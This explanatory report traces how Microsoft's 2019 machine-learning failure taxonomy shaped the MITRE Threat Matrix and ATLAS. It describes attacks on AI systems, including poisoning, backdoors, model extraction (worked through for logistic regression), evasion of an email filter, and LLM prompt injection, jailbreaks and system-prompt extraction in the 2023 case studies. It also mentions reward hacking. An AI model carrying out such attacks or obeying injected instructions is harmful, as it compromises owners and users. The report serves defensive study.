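# How Microsoft's AI failure and threat concepts spread into MITRE, NIST and industry frameworks

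## Microsoft's 2019 failure list and how to tell borrowing from a shared source

A machine learning program adjusts its internal settings until its answers fit a set of training examples, then applies those settings to new inputs. It can therefore fail in ways that ordinary software, which follows rules written by a programmer, does not. An attacker can mislead the program without breaking into it, for instance by changing a few pixels of an image. The program can also fail without an attacker, because new inputs no longer resemble the training examples. A failure mode is a named way in which such a system goes wrong.

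*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, dates the first research on these attacks to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a spam filter. By the late 2010s there were hundreds of papers, and engineers outside the field had trouble following them.

In November 2019, Microsoft and Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society published *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), which lists 17 failure modes. Eleven are intentional, meaning an adversary causes them. The other six are unintentional, meaning the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe" outcome without being attacked.

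Several public catalogues now cover the same subject. The best known come from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the federal government; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency; and OWASP, a volunteer organisation for software security. Many of Microsoft's names for failures also appear in them, but this alone is weak evidence of Microsoft's influence, because most of those names were in print before 2019.

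### The seventeen failures

The entry numbers below follow the web edition that Siva Kumar and colleagues put on Microsoft's documentation site. Reinforcement learning, which comes up in entries 12 to 14, trains a system by trial and error to act in ways that get it more of a numerical reward.

| No. | Failure | What happens | Example that the authors give |
|---|---|---|---|
| | **Intentional** | | |
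| 1 | Perturbation attack | The attacker alters a query to get the answer they want | Noise added to an X-ray image turns a "normal" reading into "abnormal" |
| 2 | Poisoning attack | The attacker contaminates the training phase, so that later answers change | Malicious samples at a rate of 8% changed the dose of a blood thinner by 75.06% for half of the patients |
| 3 | Model inversion | The attacker recovers private features behind the model through careful queries | Researchers rebuilt faces from a name and access to the model |
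| 4 | Membership inference | The attacker finds out whether a given record was in the training data | Predicting a hospital patient's main procedure (in fact the target model's ordinary job) |
| 5 | Model stealing | The attacker recreates a model by querying it | A credit-risk model on the BigML service, copied with 1,150 queries |
| 6 | Reprogramming | A crafted query makes the system do a task its creator never intended | An image classifier counts squares |
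| 7 | Adversarial example in the physical domain | The attacker makes a misleading input as a physical object | Sunglasses that defeat face recognition |
| 8 | Malicious provider recovering training data | The company that supplies the model extracts its customer's data | Researchers reconstructed faces and texts from the model alone |
| 9 | Attack on the supply chain | The attacker tampers with a model that others download and reuse | Models in a public collection, the Caffe Model Zoo |
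| 10 | Backdoor | A malicious provider plants behaviour that a secret trigger sets off | A classifier reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign bears a special sticker |
| 11 | Exploiting software dependencies | The attacker uses an ordinary bug in the software underneath the model | A corrupt image sets off a bug and the system misclassifies it |
| | **Unintentional** | | |
| 12 | Reward hacking | A reinforcement learning system earns the stated reward in a way its designers did not want | A public collection of cases from games |
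| 13 | Side effects | A reinforcement learning system disrupts its surroundings on the way to its goal | A robot told to move a box knocks over a vase |
| 14 | Distributional shift | The system cannot adapt when its environment differs from the one in testing | An agent that had learned to avoid lava fails when the lava moves slightly |
| 15 | Natural adversarial examples | The system fails on inputs that no attacker has altered | Hard cases that researchers find by searching for the system's mistakes |
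| 16 | Common corruption | The system cannot cope with tilted, zoomed or noisy images | Fog or a change of brightness lowers image-recognition scores |
| 17 | Incomplete testing | Nobody tests the system in the conditions it will meet | Worrying about doctored stop signs and overlooking one that the wind has knocked down |

For each intentional failure, Microsoft's 2019 list also records which security property is compromised (confidentiality, integrity or availability), whether the attacker needs inside knowledge of the model, and whether the attacker exceeds their authorised access.

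Some of the seventeen entries overlap. A physical adversarial example is a perturbation attack carried out on an object, and its entry refers back to the earlier analysis. The definition of a backdoor begins by comparing it to the supply chain attack, and the two entries take their examples from the same paper. A later framework that puts backdoors and tampered downloads under one heading has therefore not dropped anything.

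### Why Microsoft wanted a list

Siva Kumar and colleagues begin by noting the volume of research, with more than 200 papers in two years on adversarial attacks alone. They wanted software developers, security incident responders, lawyers and policymakers to have what they called a common vernacular. They had a first version in 2018, which they tried out with security and machine learning teams across Microsoft, 23 external partners, a standards organisation and governments, then revised in response to feedback. In those trials, software developers and lawyers tended to translate each machine learning failure into a conventional attack they already knew, such as data theft, so the team took care to point out the differences in the text.

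Microsoft also meant the list for use inside the company. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) used the new taxonomy to organise a supplement to Microsoft's bug bar, its internal scale for rating the severity of vulnerabilities. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guide for engineers who assess a system before release, follows the same scheme.

Microsoft went further in the post that launched all three documents, *Solving the challenge of securing AI and machine learning systems*, claiming that there was "no common terminology" for threats to these systems. That was too strong as a statement about research. Biggio and Roli had already classified the main attacks by the attacker's goal and by access to training or test data. Their classification included evasion (altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, which Microsoft called a perturbation attack),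 poisoning, model extraction and model inversion. It built on a taxonomy that Barreno and colleagues had started in 2006. NIST had also released a draft taxonomy in October 2019, a month before Microsoft's, according to an endnote in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023).

Siva Kumar and colleagues cite two 2018 surveys of attacks, by Li and colleagues and by Chakraborty and colleagues, and two treatments of failures without an attacker, by Ortega and Maini and by Amodei and colleagues. Their claim is narrower than the launch post's. They say that earlier taxonomies covered either attacks or failures without an attacker, and that theirs covers both. The complaint about vocabulary is more accurate for the people the list was meant for, since an incident responder in 2019 was unlikely to have read Barreno.

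### Where the names came from

Nearly every entry in Microsoft's 2019 list cites earlier work, and in several cases that work supplied the entry's name, definition and example.

For model inversion, Microsoft cites a 2015 paper by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart that has the term in its title. Fredrikson and other colleagues had introduced the attack a year earlier, in a study of models that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The PDF edition of Microsoft's list reproduces, word for word, a passage from the 2015 paper about a survey on how people like their steak. The researchers used a decision tree fitted to 332 people's answers to infer which of them had admitted to infidelity.

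The name and definition of membership inference come from Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Their attack uses the fact that models often behave differently on records they trained on. The attacker builds "shadow" models that imitate the target, using known training records, then trains another model on their outputs to tell members from non-members. Shokri and colleagues describe the aim as determining "whether a given data record was part of the model's training dataset or not", and Microsoft's definition contains the same fourteen-word phrase.

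Microsoft's example, however, is wrong. Shokri and colleagues attacked a model that predicted each patient's main procedure from Texas hospital records. They tried to determine whether a particular hospital stay was among the 10,000 records used to train the model. For half of the procedure classes, more than 70% of the records that the attack flagged as training records were correctly identified, compared with 50% for guessing.

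The source for Microsoft's reprogramming entry is Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein's *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018). They drew small grids containing one to ten squares, surrounded each grid with a specially computed frame, and fed the result to networks trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first ten object labels stood for the numbers one to ten, so an answer of "white shark" meant three squares. Microsoft's entry keeps the squares but wrongly describes ImageNet as a system that classifies images.

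Microsoft's definition of a backdoor and its supply chain example both come from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The definition repeats a passage of the paper's introduction almost verbatim; the main changes are that "should" became "would" and a remark about transfer learning (adapting an existing model to a new task) was dropped. Gu and colleagues also inspected the Caffe Model Zoo and found 22 entries without a checksum, a short code used to verify a download, and one model whose checksum did not match its file. In a footnote, they guessed that the model's author had updated it and forgotten to change the checksum, but Microsoft's version treats the mismatch as a sign of tampering.

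Entry 8, on the malicious provider, has no surviving reference in the web edition, where the bibliography skips item 18. The likely source is *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017), which uses the phrase "malicious ML provider" and reports extracting training data from models for face recognition and text analysis.

The two broadest entries, perturbation and poisoning, have no single source. "Perturbation" was already a common word in the field, and Microsoft used it to name the class that Biggio and Roli call evasion. "Poisoning" was already a standard term, as was its division into targeted attacks, aimed at particular cases, and indiscriminate ones. But one of the two examples under poisoning is Microsoft's own Twitter chatbot, Tay, whose conversations became offensive because it learned from what users had said to it.

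The unintentional failures draw just as heavily on earlier work. The example of a robot knocking over a vase is quoted from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Amodei and colleagues, the lava example comes from a 2017 paper by Leike and colleagues, and entries 15 and 17 are both based on a 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues.

### A test for borrowing

With so much of the list taken from papers that everyone in the field could read, a later framework that contains "membership inference" may have taken it from Microsoft or straight from Shokri and colleagues. Comparing any one concept in the two documents can give four results:

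- Documented borrowing. The later framework shares authors with Microsoft's list, cites it, acknowledges it or copies its wording. Only this result earns Microsoft credit.
- Same word without a citation. If an earlier paper already used the word, a shared source explains the match at least as well as borrowing does.
- Same idea under another word. The later authors knew of the attack but chose, or inherited, a different name for it. This counts somewhat against borrowing, though people do rename what they take.
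- Absent. The later framework has no counterpart.

The comparison has to go concept by concept, because a citation shows that the later authors knew the document but not which entries they took from it. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), which presented the Threat Matrix that the company built with MITRE, lists the 2019 taxonomy among Microsoft's earlier releases. The listing shows that the matrix's creators knew of the taxonomy, but not where they got any particular attack.

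NIST's October 2019 draft cannot have copied Microsoft's published list, which came out that November, but an early version of the list had by then been circulating among outside reviewers for up to a year. Siva Kumar and colleagues thank the 23 partners and the standards and government reviewers without naming them, so NIST may or may not have been among them. The test does not credit Microsoft's list as a source unless a document shows contact.

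A framework that uses Microsoft's backdoor definition may have copied it from Gu and colleagues instead, and the small differences between the two versions would help identify the source. Microsoft's mistakes are even better evidence. A framework that gives the prediction of a patient's procedure as an example of membership inference almost certainly got it from Microsoft, directly or through someone else, because anyone working from Shokri and colleagues' paper would be unlikely to use that example. The absence of the error doesn't rule out borrowing, because a careful borrower would check the original paper and correct it.

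### The test applied to model stealing

Entry 5 goes back to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Companies such as Amazon and BigML charged customers to query models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The services returned a confidence value with each answer, which gave customers enough information to copy the model.

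The simplest case is logistic regression, a model that turns d input numbers, the vector x, into a probability p by way of d weights w and a constant β:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

This rearranges to ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. The attacker chose x and the service returned p, so each query gave one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. With d weights and one constant, d + 1 random queries are enough, with high probability, to recover them all. Decision trees have no such formula, so the attackers used the confidence values as rough identifiers for paths through the tree and searched for those paths. They attacked models they had trained on public data in their own accounts, and their copies matched the originals on every input they tested.

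Microsoft cites the paper and uses its BigML result, so the debt to Tramèr and colleagues is documented. The name is theirs as well, but they had two. "Stealing" is in the title, while the text mostly speaks of "model extraction". Both words were therefore available to anyone who read the paper, and later writers divided between them:

- The same BigML and Amazon attacks appear as model extraction in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), two years before Microsoft's list.
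- Biggio and Roli put "Model extraction / stealing" in a single cell of their grid.
- Four of the five authors of Microsoft's list had used both terms a year earlier: Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, write of model stealing in the abstract and of model extraction in a section heading.
- "Model extraction attack" is the heading in *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019), a survey from the same month as Microsoft's list.

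A framework that lists "model extraction" shares the idea in Microsoft's list but uses a different term, which most probably comes from Tramèr and colleagues and need not have passed through Microsoft. A framework that lists "model stealing" without a citation uses Microsoft's term, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because the founding paper had "stealing" in its title. Either case would count as documented borrowing only if there were a citation, an acknowledgement, a shared author or copied text.

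Siva Kumar and colleagues write that 1,150 queries were enough to extract the BigML model "within 10 minutes", but Tramèr and colleagues measured 631 seconds, or about 10.5 minutes. Repeating the "within 10 minutes" figure would therefore identify a later text as a copy of Siva Kumar and colleagues' account.

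## The 2020 Adversarial ML Threat Matrix

On 22 October 2020, eleven months after Microsoft's failure list came out, Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. It is a table of methods for attacking machine learning (ML) systems, arranged by the stage of the attack. The layout comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks. In its announcement, MITRE named eleven other partners: Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, Deep Instinct, Two Six Labs, PricewaterhouseCoopers, the University of Toronto, Cardiff University, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), which studies machine learning security. MITRE renamed the matrix ATLAS in 2021, but the data file of *ATLAS* (2020) still gives 23 October 2020 as the creation date.

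### Who wrote it

The contributor table in MITRE's online repository has 42 names, 20 of them from Microsoft. MITRE, NVIDIA and BIML have four each, Toronto has three, and most of the others have one. PricewaterhouseCoopers has none, although the announcement lists it as a partner. Two of the Microsoft contributors, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and Jeffrey Snover, co-wrote the 2019 failure list, and two more, Sharon Xia and Andi Comissioneru, are thanked in it. Siva Kumar also wrote Microsoft's launch post with his colleague Ann Johnson, according to PortSwigger's *Framework aimed at helping security pros detect and remediate threats*.

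A draft of 29 September 2020, which MITRE (2020) kept in the same repository, is a better guide to who did the writing than a count of names. It gives a Microsoft address for questions and for requests for an editable copy of the matrix. It also contains a primer called "Adversarial ML 101", with a table of nine attacks. Eight of them are intentional failures from the 2019 list, and the one-line definitions of poisoning, reprogramming and the supply chain attack are identical in the two documents. Both documents also contain the same grammatical error, in describing an attacker who "compromises the ML models as it is being downloaded for use".

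The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix borrowed from Microsoft, as shared authors and copied wording document, and the primer shows which entries the contributors took. Most of those attacks came from academic papers, so the contributors borrowed Microsoft's selection and phrasing.

The contributors also renamed "perturbation attack" to "evasion attack", the term Biggio and Roli had used in their survey, so Microsoft's own staff had dropped Microsoft's term within a year. They added a ninth attack, model replication, which means building a working copy of a model that is generally less faithful to the original than a stolen model would be.

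### Why the authors chose the ATT&CK form

ATT&CK is a grid in which each column is a tactic, the attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting into the network. The entries below it are techniques for achieving that aim, such as phishing. An analyst who finds signs of one technique can use the grid to work out what the attacker probably did earlier and might do next.

Microsoft saw attacks on machine learning as a problem for security teams, and used the ATT&CK format so that analysts would not have to learn a new framework. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cites a survey from that month in which more than 80% of companies used ATT&CK in their security response. In Microsoft's survey of 28 organisations, 25 lacked the tools to secure their machine learning systems, and security analysts in particular tended to see the risk as futuristic.

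Microsoft also quoted a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 30% of all AI cyberattacks through 2022 would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial samples. MITRE's repository omits the word "AI", which turns the forecast into a much broader claim about all cyberattacks. Later sources that quote the broader version probably took it, directly or indirectly, from the matrix.

### Columns and colours

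MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) has seven columns in its description dated 16 October, six days before the release. The table below lists some entries from each column, divided by whether the step depends on machine learning.

| Column | Steps that also work against other systems | Steps that depend on machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Searching public information about the target | Finding the model; gathering similar data; copying the model |
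| Initial Access | Phishing; using someone's valid account | Supplying a pre-trained model with a backdoor |
| Execution | Calling functions of the operating system | Getting the victim to run an unsafe model |
| Persistence | Altering accounts; planting malicious code in a cloud software package | Keeping access through an unsafe model |
| Defense Evasion | None | Evasion attacks; poisoning of data or of the model |
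| Exfiltration | Taking files from insecure storage | Membership inference; model inversion; model stealing |
| Impact | Encrypting data for ransom | Causing errors until people lose confidence in the model |

The contributors asked readers to interpret the matrix's column names differently from those in ATT&CK. "Persistence" in ATT&CK means keeping a foothold in a company's network, while in the matrix it means keeping one in the network's machine learning part. Because the contributors had found that some attackers used only conventional methods, some used only machine learning methods and some used both, they printed techniques specific to machine learning in orange and techniques taken directly from ATT&CK in white.

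The fifth column doesn't fit ATT&CK's vocabulary well, because fooling a model is often the goal of an attack rather than a way to hide from defenders. The contributors seem to have noticed this mismatch. TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020), which described the matrix after its release, calls the column "model evasion".

MITRE and Microsoft described the matrix as a first attempt, and the October text was unfinished. Six entries have only the word "stub" as a description, and the entry on defacement, under Impact, repeats the description of evasion attacks word for word. The contributors chose to list only known techniques, not to rank them by risk and not to prescribe defences yet. They planned to add defences later, such as rounding off the confidence scores that a service returns, which would give someone trying to steal the model less information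 per query.

### What Microsoft's experience contributed

Microsoft said the matrix drew on two lessons from its own work. The first was that model stealing is usually a step towards evasion rather than the attacker's final goal. An attacker with a copy of the model can test thousands of altered inputs on it in private, then send only the ones that worked to the real system. The matrix calls these stages offline evasion and online evasion. Model stealing therefore appears twice in the grid with the same description, under Reconnaissance as preparation and under Exfiltration as theft.

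Tramèr and colleagues had pointed out in 2016 that a copied model helps an attacker get past a spam or malware detector. Microsoft may well have confirmed this link through its own experience, but it did not discover it. The matrix added the link to a tool that analysts used.

The second lesson was that attackers combine machine learning techniques with conventional ones such as phishing and lateral movement (moving from one compromised machine to others on the network). The matrix has an entry for phishing but none for lateral movement, even though ATT&CK has a column for it.

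### The first case studies

The contributors accompanied the matrix with case studies, which they chose to cover a range of attacks, attackers, uses and ways of running a model. The September draft has six, plus a placeholder for one by MITRE:

- Clearview AI, a face recognition company, had misconfigured its code repository so that anyone could register an account. A security researcher did so and found credentials, copies of the company's applications and keys to storage holding 70,000 video samples. He used no machine learning technique at all.
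- Two researchers rebuilt GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI was releasing in stages, before OpenAI had released the largest version. They collected training data similar to OpenAI's, altered a public model called Grover so that it trained towards the same objective as GPT-2, and trained it.
- Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected the scores that the security company Proofpoint's email filter wrote into message headers. They used the scores to train a copy of the filter, looked for messages that the copy would let through, and applied what they learned to get malicious emails past the real one.
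- Twitter users turned Microsoft's chatbot Tay abusive.
- Microsoft's red team, staff who attack their own company's systems to test them, used a valid account to find the model and training data of an internal service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. They worked out misleading inputs offline and replayed them through the service's interface.
- A team at Bosch attacked an internal device that ran its model locally. They fed it synthetic data through its sensor to extract the model, then used the copy to design misleading inputs.

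In the GPT-2 study, the contributors explained how replicating a model differs from stealing it. In the September draft they called the theft "model stealing", as Microsoft had in 2019. By 23 October, the day after the release, the term in the same passage on MITRE's *Case Studies Page* (2020) was "model extraction", while the matrix text from a week earlier still had "ML Model Stealing".

The selection of case studies also changed. The page of 16 October still had the Bosch exercise, along with a second one by Microsoft's red team, on a product for running AI on local devices. A week later the Bosch case was gone without explanation, though its author was still listed as a contributor. A completed study had replaced MITRE's placeholder. In it, MITRE's red team used a specially designed physical patch to make a commercial face identification service misidentify someone.

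Microsoft described the matrix as grounded in real attacks. The seven case studies of 23 October support the claim that attacks work against systems in commercial use, but they provide little evidence of what hostile attackers do, because only the Tay case involved hostile strangers. Three of the others are exercises by Microsoft's and MITRE's red teams, with no public source. Researchers carried out the Proofpoint attack and found the Clearview exposure, and the GPT-2 copy involved no break-in.

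Outsiders supplied two cases in December 2020 that were stronger in this respect. Christiaan Beek of the security company McAfee reported that someone had made mutated versions of a ransomware sample and uploaded them to a virus-sharing platform. Several security vendors then classified the files as ransomware, even though most of the files would not run. A team at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, described attackers who turned stolen photographs into video and fed it to a face recognition system through a fake camera app.

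### Tay as a failure and as a sequence

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, and withdrew it within a day because it was posting offensive messages. In the 2019 list, Siva Kumar and colleagues give Tay one sentence under poisoning. They classify the attack as a loss of integrity caused by an attacker who had no inside knowledge of the model and did not exceed authorised access.

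The case study turns the same episode into three steps:

1. Tay used its conversations with Twitter users as training data.
2. Ordinary users coordinated to deface Tay by exploiting this feedback loop.
3. Their messages poisoned the training data, and Tay produced more offensive material.

Attackers carried out only the second step. The first was a decision by Tay's designers, and the third was the result. The order shows where Microsoft could have intervened, for example by checking messages before training on them or by watching for many users pushing the chatbot in one direction. The 2019 entry also describes the feedback loop, but not the coordination, the intent or the order of events.

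The matrix's entries fit Tay less well. The nearest are data poisoning, under Defense Evasion, and defacement, under Impact. The data poisoning entry mainly describes attackers who alter a dataset to plant a weakness they can trigger later. Its four variants cover wrong labels (in two forms), contaminated open-source data and added noise, but not a system that learns from its users while it is running. The defacement entry contains a misplaced description of evasion attacks.

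Gary McGraw, who leads BIML and contributed to the matrix, later described a category that fits Tay much better. *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (McGraw, 2022) lists "online system manipulation" among the five most important risks. It occurs when a system keeps learning during use and an attacker gradually pushes it in the wrong direction. McGraw advises engineers to consider where the data comes from, which algorithm they choose and how they operate the system, all of which are design decisions.

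### From a list of failures to a series of steps

Each entry in the 2019 list can stand alone, but the matrix requires an attack to have a starting point. This corrects a weakness in the list that Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, had identified in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) on his Shostack + Friends Blog. In Microsoft's example, doctoring an X-ray supposedly required no special privileges. Shostack sketched the hospital system around the model and pointed out that an attacker who had altered an image would still need permission to write it back into the store of clinical images. In the matrix, an analyst would look for that missing step under Initial Access.

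He had also found Microsoft's threat modelling guide, a companion to the 2019 list, "very Tay-focused", because three of its eight questions about harm to customers concerned trolling or bad publicity. Tay was thus prominent in Microsoft's guidance before it became a case study for the matrix.

Nine of the eleven intentional failures have some counterpart in the October text.

| Intentional failure in the 2019 list | Counterpart in the matrix text of 16 October 2020 |
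|---|---|
| Perturbation attack | Evasion attack, under Defense Evasion |
| Poisoning attack | Data poisoning, under Defense Evasion |
| Model inversion | Same name, under Exfiltration |
| Membership inference | Same name, under Exfiltration |
| Model stealing | Same name, under Reconnaissance and Exfiltration |
| Reprogramming | None |
| Adversarial example in the physical domain | "Exploit Physical Environment", under Reconnaissance, a stub |
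| Malicious provider recovering training data | None |
| Attack on the supply chain | Pre-trained model with a backdoor, under Initial Access |
| Backdoor | The same entry, and model poisoning under Defense Evasion |
| Exploiting software dependencies | Exploiting publicly known flaws in a package, under Impact, with no description |

Reprogramming is in the primer but not in the matrix, perhaps because the contributors accepted only techniques they had vetted against production systems. The matrix also omits the 2019 notes on which security property an attack compromises and whether the attacker exceeds their authorised access.

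The matrix doesn't include the six unintentional failures as such, because each of its columns is an attacker's aim. But it lists one of them, "common corruption" (the 2019 entry on foggy or tilted images), as an example technique for an evasion attack. The weakness in the model is the same, but in the matrix an adversary produces the fog or tilt deliberately. Siva Kumar and colleagues had taken the idea from research by Hendrycks and Dietterich on how well image recognition withstands such changes. It probably reached the matrix through Microsoft's list, since the two share authors, but the matrix has no citation that would confirm this.

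### The objection to catalogues of attacks

Early in the year, before the matrix existed, BIML (2020) criticised this way of working in an analysis of machine learning systems. It complained that researchers and journalists were repeating the early days of computer security, when people found a bug, publicised it and moved on to the next. It called for "real security engineering" in place of the "attack of the day". Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems* contrasted the analysis with earlier work, which had mostly tried to protect running systems from particular attacks and had neglected how to design them securely.

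BIML's alternative starts from a diagram that divides a generic machine learning system into nine components, from raw data through the learning algorithm to the outputs. It identifies 78 risks, including 28 in the three components that handle data and ten that affect the system as a whole. Many of the risks do not require an attacker. One is overfitting, where a model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. McGraw objects to the name "adversarial machine learning" because it implies an attacker. He thinks no system that is unreliable and fragile can be secure.

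*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) makes a related criticism of general surveys of attacks, which mostly leave out the design of the larger system. This criticism applies only partly to the matrix. Its contributors included the white entries and the Clearview case because the model is part of a larger system, but they gave no advice on redesigning that system.

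In the announcement, Mikel Rodriguez, who directed machine learning research at MITRE, said security teams should work from real threats, as the matrix does, because people who try to imagine every possible vulnerability will "never get anywhere". He was answering a question about red teaming, not replying to BIML, but his argument applies there too. He also thought the matrix would help analysts see how vulnerabilities that academics study separately "play off one another".

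The second point is stronger, and the Proofpoint case supports it, because stealing the model would have been a minor loss if it had not led to evasion. The first depends on how well the known cases represent the threat, and in October 2020 most of them came from researchers and in-house testers. In the same interview, MITRE's chief futurist, Charles Clancy, said that AI is not usually the first route adversaries take. The matrix does not rank its techniques, so an analyst cannot use it to judge how likely attacks on AI are compared with other routes.

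The dispute is partly about which readers each approach serves. An analyst monitoring a running system needs to know what an attack looks like, and knowing about overfitting will rarely help with that. An engineer still choosing training data gets more from BIML's questions. BIML never rejected attack lists outright. It maintains a short taxonomy of its own, and four of its members contributed to the matrix. Its objection has more force against Microsoft's change of direction, because the 2019 list included failures with and without an attacker, while the ATT&CK format could include only those with one.

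## MITRE ATLAS from 2021 to 2026

MITRE and Microsoft released a second version of the Threat Matrix in spring 2021 and renamed it ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* lists Cardiff University, Citadel AI, McAfee and Palo Alto Networks among the organisations that worked on it with them. Christina Liaghati, the operations manager of MITRE's AI centre, said the matrix needed "a stronger name to foster even more community adoption".

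Microsoft's arguments for the matrix carried over along with the grid. Eidson cites Microsoft's 2020 survey and repeats Gartner's forecast in the broader wording that covers all cyberattacks.

### Sixteen tactics, fourteen of them from ATT&CK

MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques (narrower forms of a technique) and 13 case studies, according to its release note, *June 2021* (2021). MITRE had imported 14 of the tactics from ATT&CK, which then had 14 for company networks.

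The other two tactics have no equivalent in ATT&CK. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, such as sending it queries, obtaining a full copy or controlling what its camera sees. AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack by training a stand-in for the target model, poisoning the target or designing misleading inputs. MITRE warns that defenders can do little about some of this work because attackers do it offline. The contributors to the 2020 matrix called such private testing "offline evasion".

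The data file that MITRE released in July 2026, version 2026.07, again has 16 tactics.

| ATLAS tactic | ATT&CK counterpart | Column in the 2020 matrix? | Created in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Model Access | None | No | May 2021 |
| AI Attack Staging | None | No | May 2021 |
| Reconnaissance | TA0043 | Yes | January 2022 |
| Resource Development | TA0042 | No | January 2022 |
| Initial Access | TA0001 | Yes | January 2022 |
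| Execution | TA0002 | Yes | January 2022 |
| Persistence | TA0003 | Yes | January 2022 |
| Defense Evasion | TA0005 | Yes | January 2022 |
| Discovery | TA0007 | No | January 2022 |
| Collection | TA0009 | No | January 2022 |
| Exfiltration | TA0010 | Yes | January 2022 |
| Impact | TA0040 | Yes | January 2022 |
| Privilege Escalation | TA0004 | No | October 2023 |
| Credential Access | TA0006 | No | October 2023 |
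| Command and Control | TA0011 | No | April 2024 |
| Lateral Movement | TA0008 | No | October 2025 |

ATLAS has not always had 16 tactics. Judging by the dates, MITRE seems to have replaced ten of the imported tactics with versions rewritten for AI in January 2022, dropped the other four, and later restored those four one or two at a time. MITRE's count of 15 tactics in September 2025 fits this, since only Lateral Movement, which was also absent from the 2020 matrix, was still missing.

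MITRE has also redefined Defense Evasion, the column that fitted worst in 2020, as avoiding detection by security software that uses AI. The tactic also covers jailbreaks that bypass a language model's own guardrails and exploits that bypass ordinary security features. MITRE links fooling a model to Impact, the tactic for disrupting or corrupting a system, as well. The pointer from Defense Evasion to ATT&CK may need updating. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for ATT&CK, the April 2026 release split Defense Evasion in two, and ATT&CK now has 15 tactics for company networks. Three months later, ATLAS still has a single Defense Evasion tactic.

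### How the number of techniques grew

Each ATLAS technique has an identifier, such as AML.T0015, whose prefix presumably stands for "adversarial machine learning" and survives from the old name. The 2026.07 file has 94 techniques numbered up to AML.T0108, and the numbering continues to at least AML.T0115. Of those 94, 31 date from May 2021, four from 2022, ten from 2023, one from 2024, 43 from 2025 and five from early 2026. Gaps in the numbering suggest that MITRE has withdrawn or merged some entries, so the early years may have produced more techniques than these counts show.

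Nearly half of the 94 therefore date from a single year. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations (defences) and 33 case studies for September 2025, but 73 of the techniques in the later file have creation dates up to the end of that month. The September release added seven techniques, which matches the difference, so *Updates* may give the total from before those additions.

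MITRE also changed "ML" to "AI" in its vocabulary. AML.T0005 is "Create Proxy ML Model" in an older copy of the data kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, and "Create Proxy AI Model" in the 2026 file.

### Arsenal and the generative AI additions of 2023

Microsoft remained MITRE's most visible partner through 2023. In March, MITRE (2023) announced Arsenal, a plug-in that the two organisations had built to let security staff rehearse attacks on machine learning systems. It connects three things:

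- CALDERA, MITRE's platform for automating an imitation attacker's steps
- Counterfit, Microsoft's library of ready-made attacks on models
- ATLAS, which defines the techniques that the steps carry out

A tester chooses an attacker profile in CALDERA, and Arsenal uses Counterfit's code for the steps aimed at the model. The tester does not need a deep background in machine learning. Charles Clancy of MITRE thought existing tools were better suited to research on single weaknesses than to the threats a system faces inside a company's network. Arsenal's first version had only a few profiles, which the partners took from public information.

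Arsenal shows Microsoft contributing software to ATLAS rather than concepts. The techniques it automated were already in the catalogue.

The generative AI update was a change to the catalogue itself. On 6 November, MITRE (2023) announced that it and Microsoft had added attacks on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The corresponding entries in the data file date from 25 October, and include:

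- LLM Prompt Injection, where an attacker's text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions, with a direct and an indirect form
- LLM Jailbreak, where the attacker gets the model to ignore its safety restrictions
- LLM Data Leakage, where a prompt draws out private information
- Extract LLM System Prompt, where the attacker obtains the developer's hidden instructions
- Spearphishing via Social Engineering LLM, where a chatbot tries to talk a particular person into giving up secrets
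- LLM Plugin Compromise, where the attacker uses the model's connections to other services

MITRE credited the update to both organisations, with feedback from the wider ATLAS community, and did not say who wrote which entry. The record therefore documents a collaboration but does not support crediting Microsoft with any particular technique. Several of the terms, including "prompt injection", were already in use before the update.

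The update included case studies of three incidents from 2023, none of which targeted a Microsoft product. In one, a malicious website could take control of a ChatGPT session through a plug-in and extract the conversation history. In another, a demonstration called PoisonGPT, people altered a language model to give false facts and uploaded it to the largest public collection of models. In the third, an attacker used prompt injection to gain access to the GPT-3 API key of MathGPT, an application that answered mathematics questions with GPT-3.

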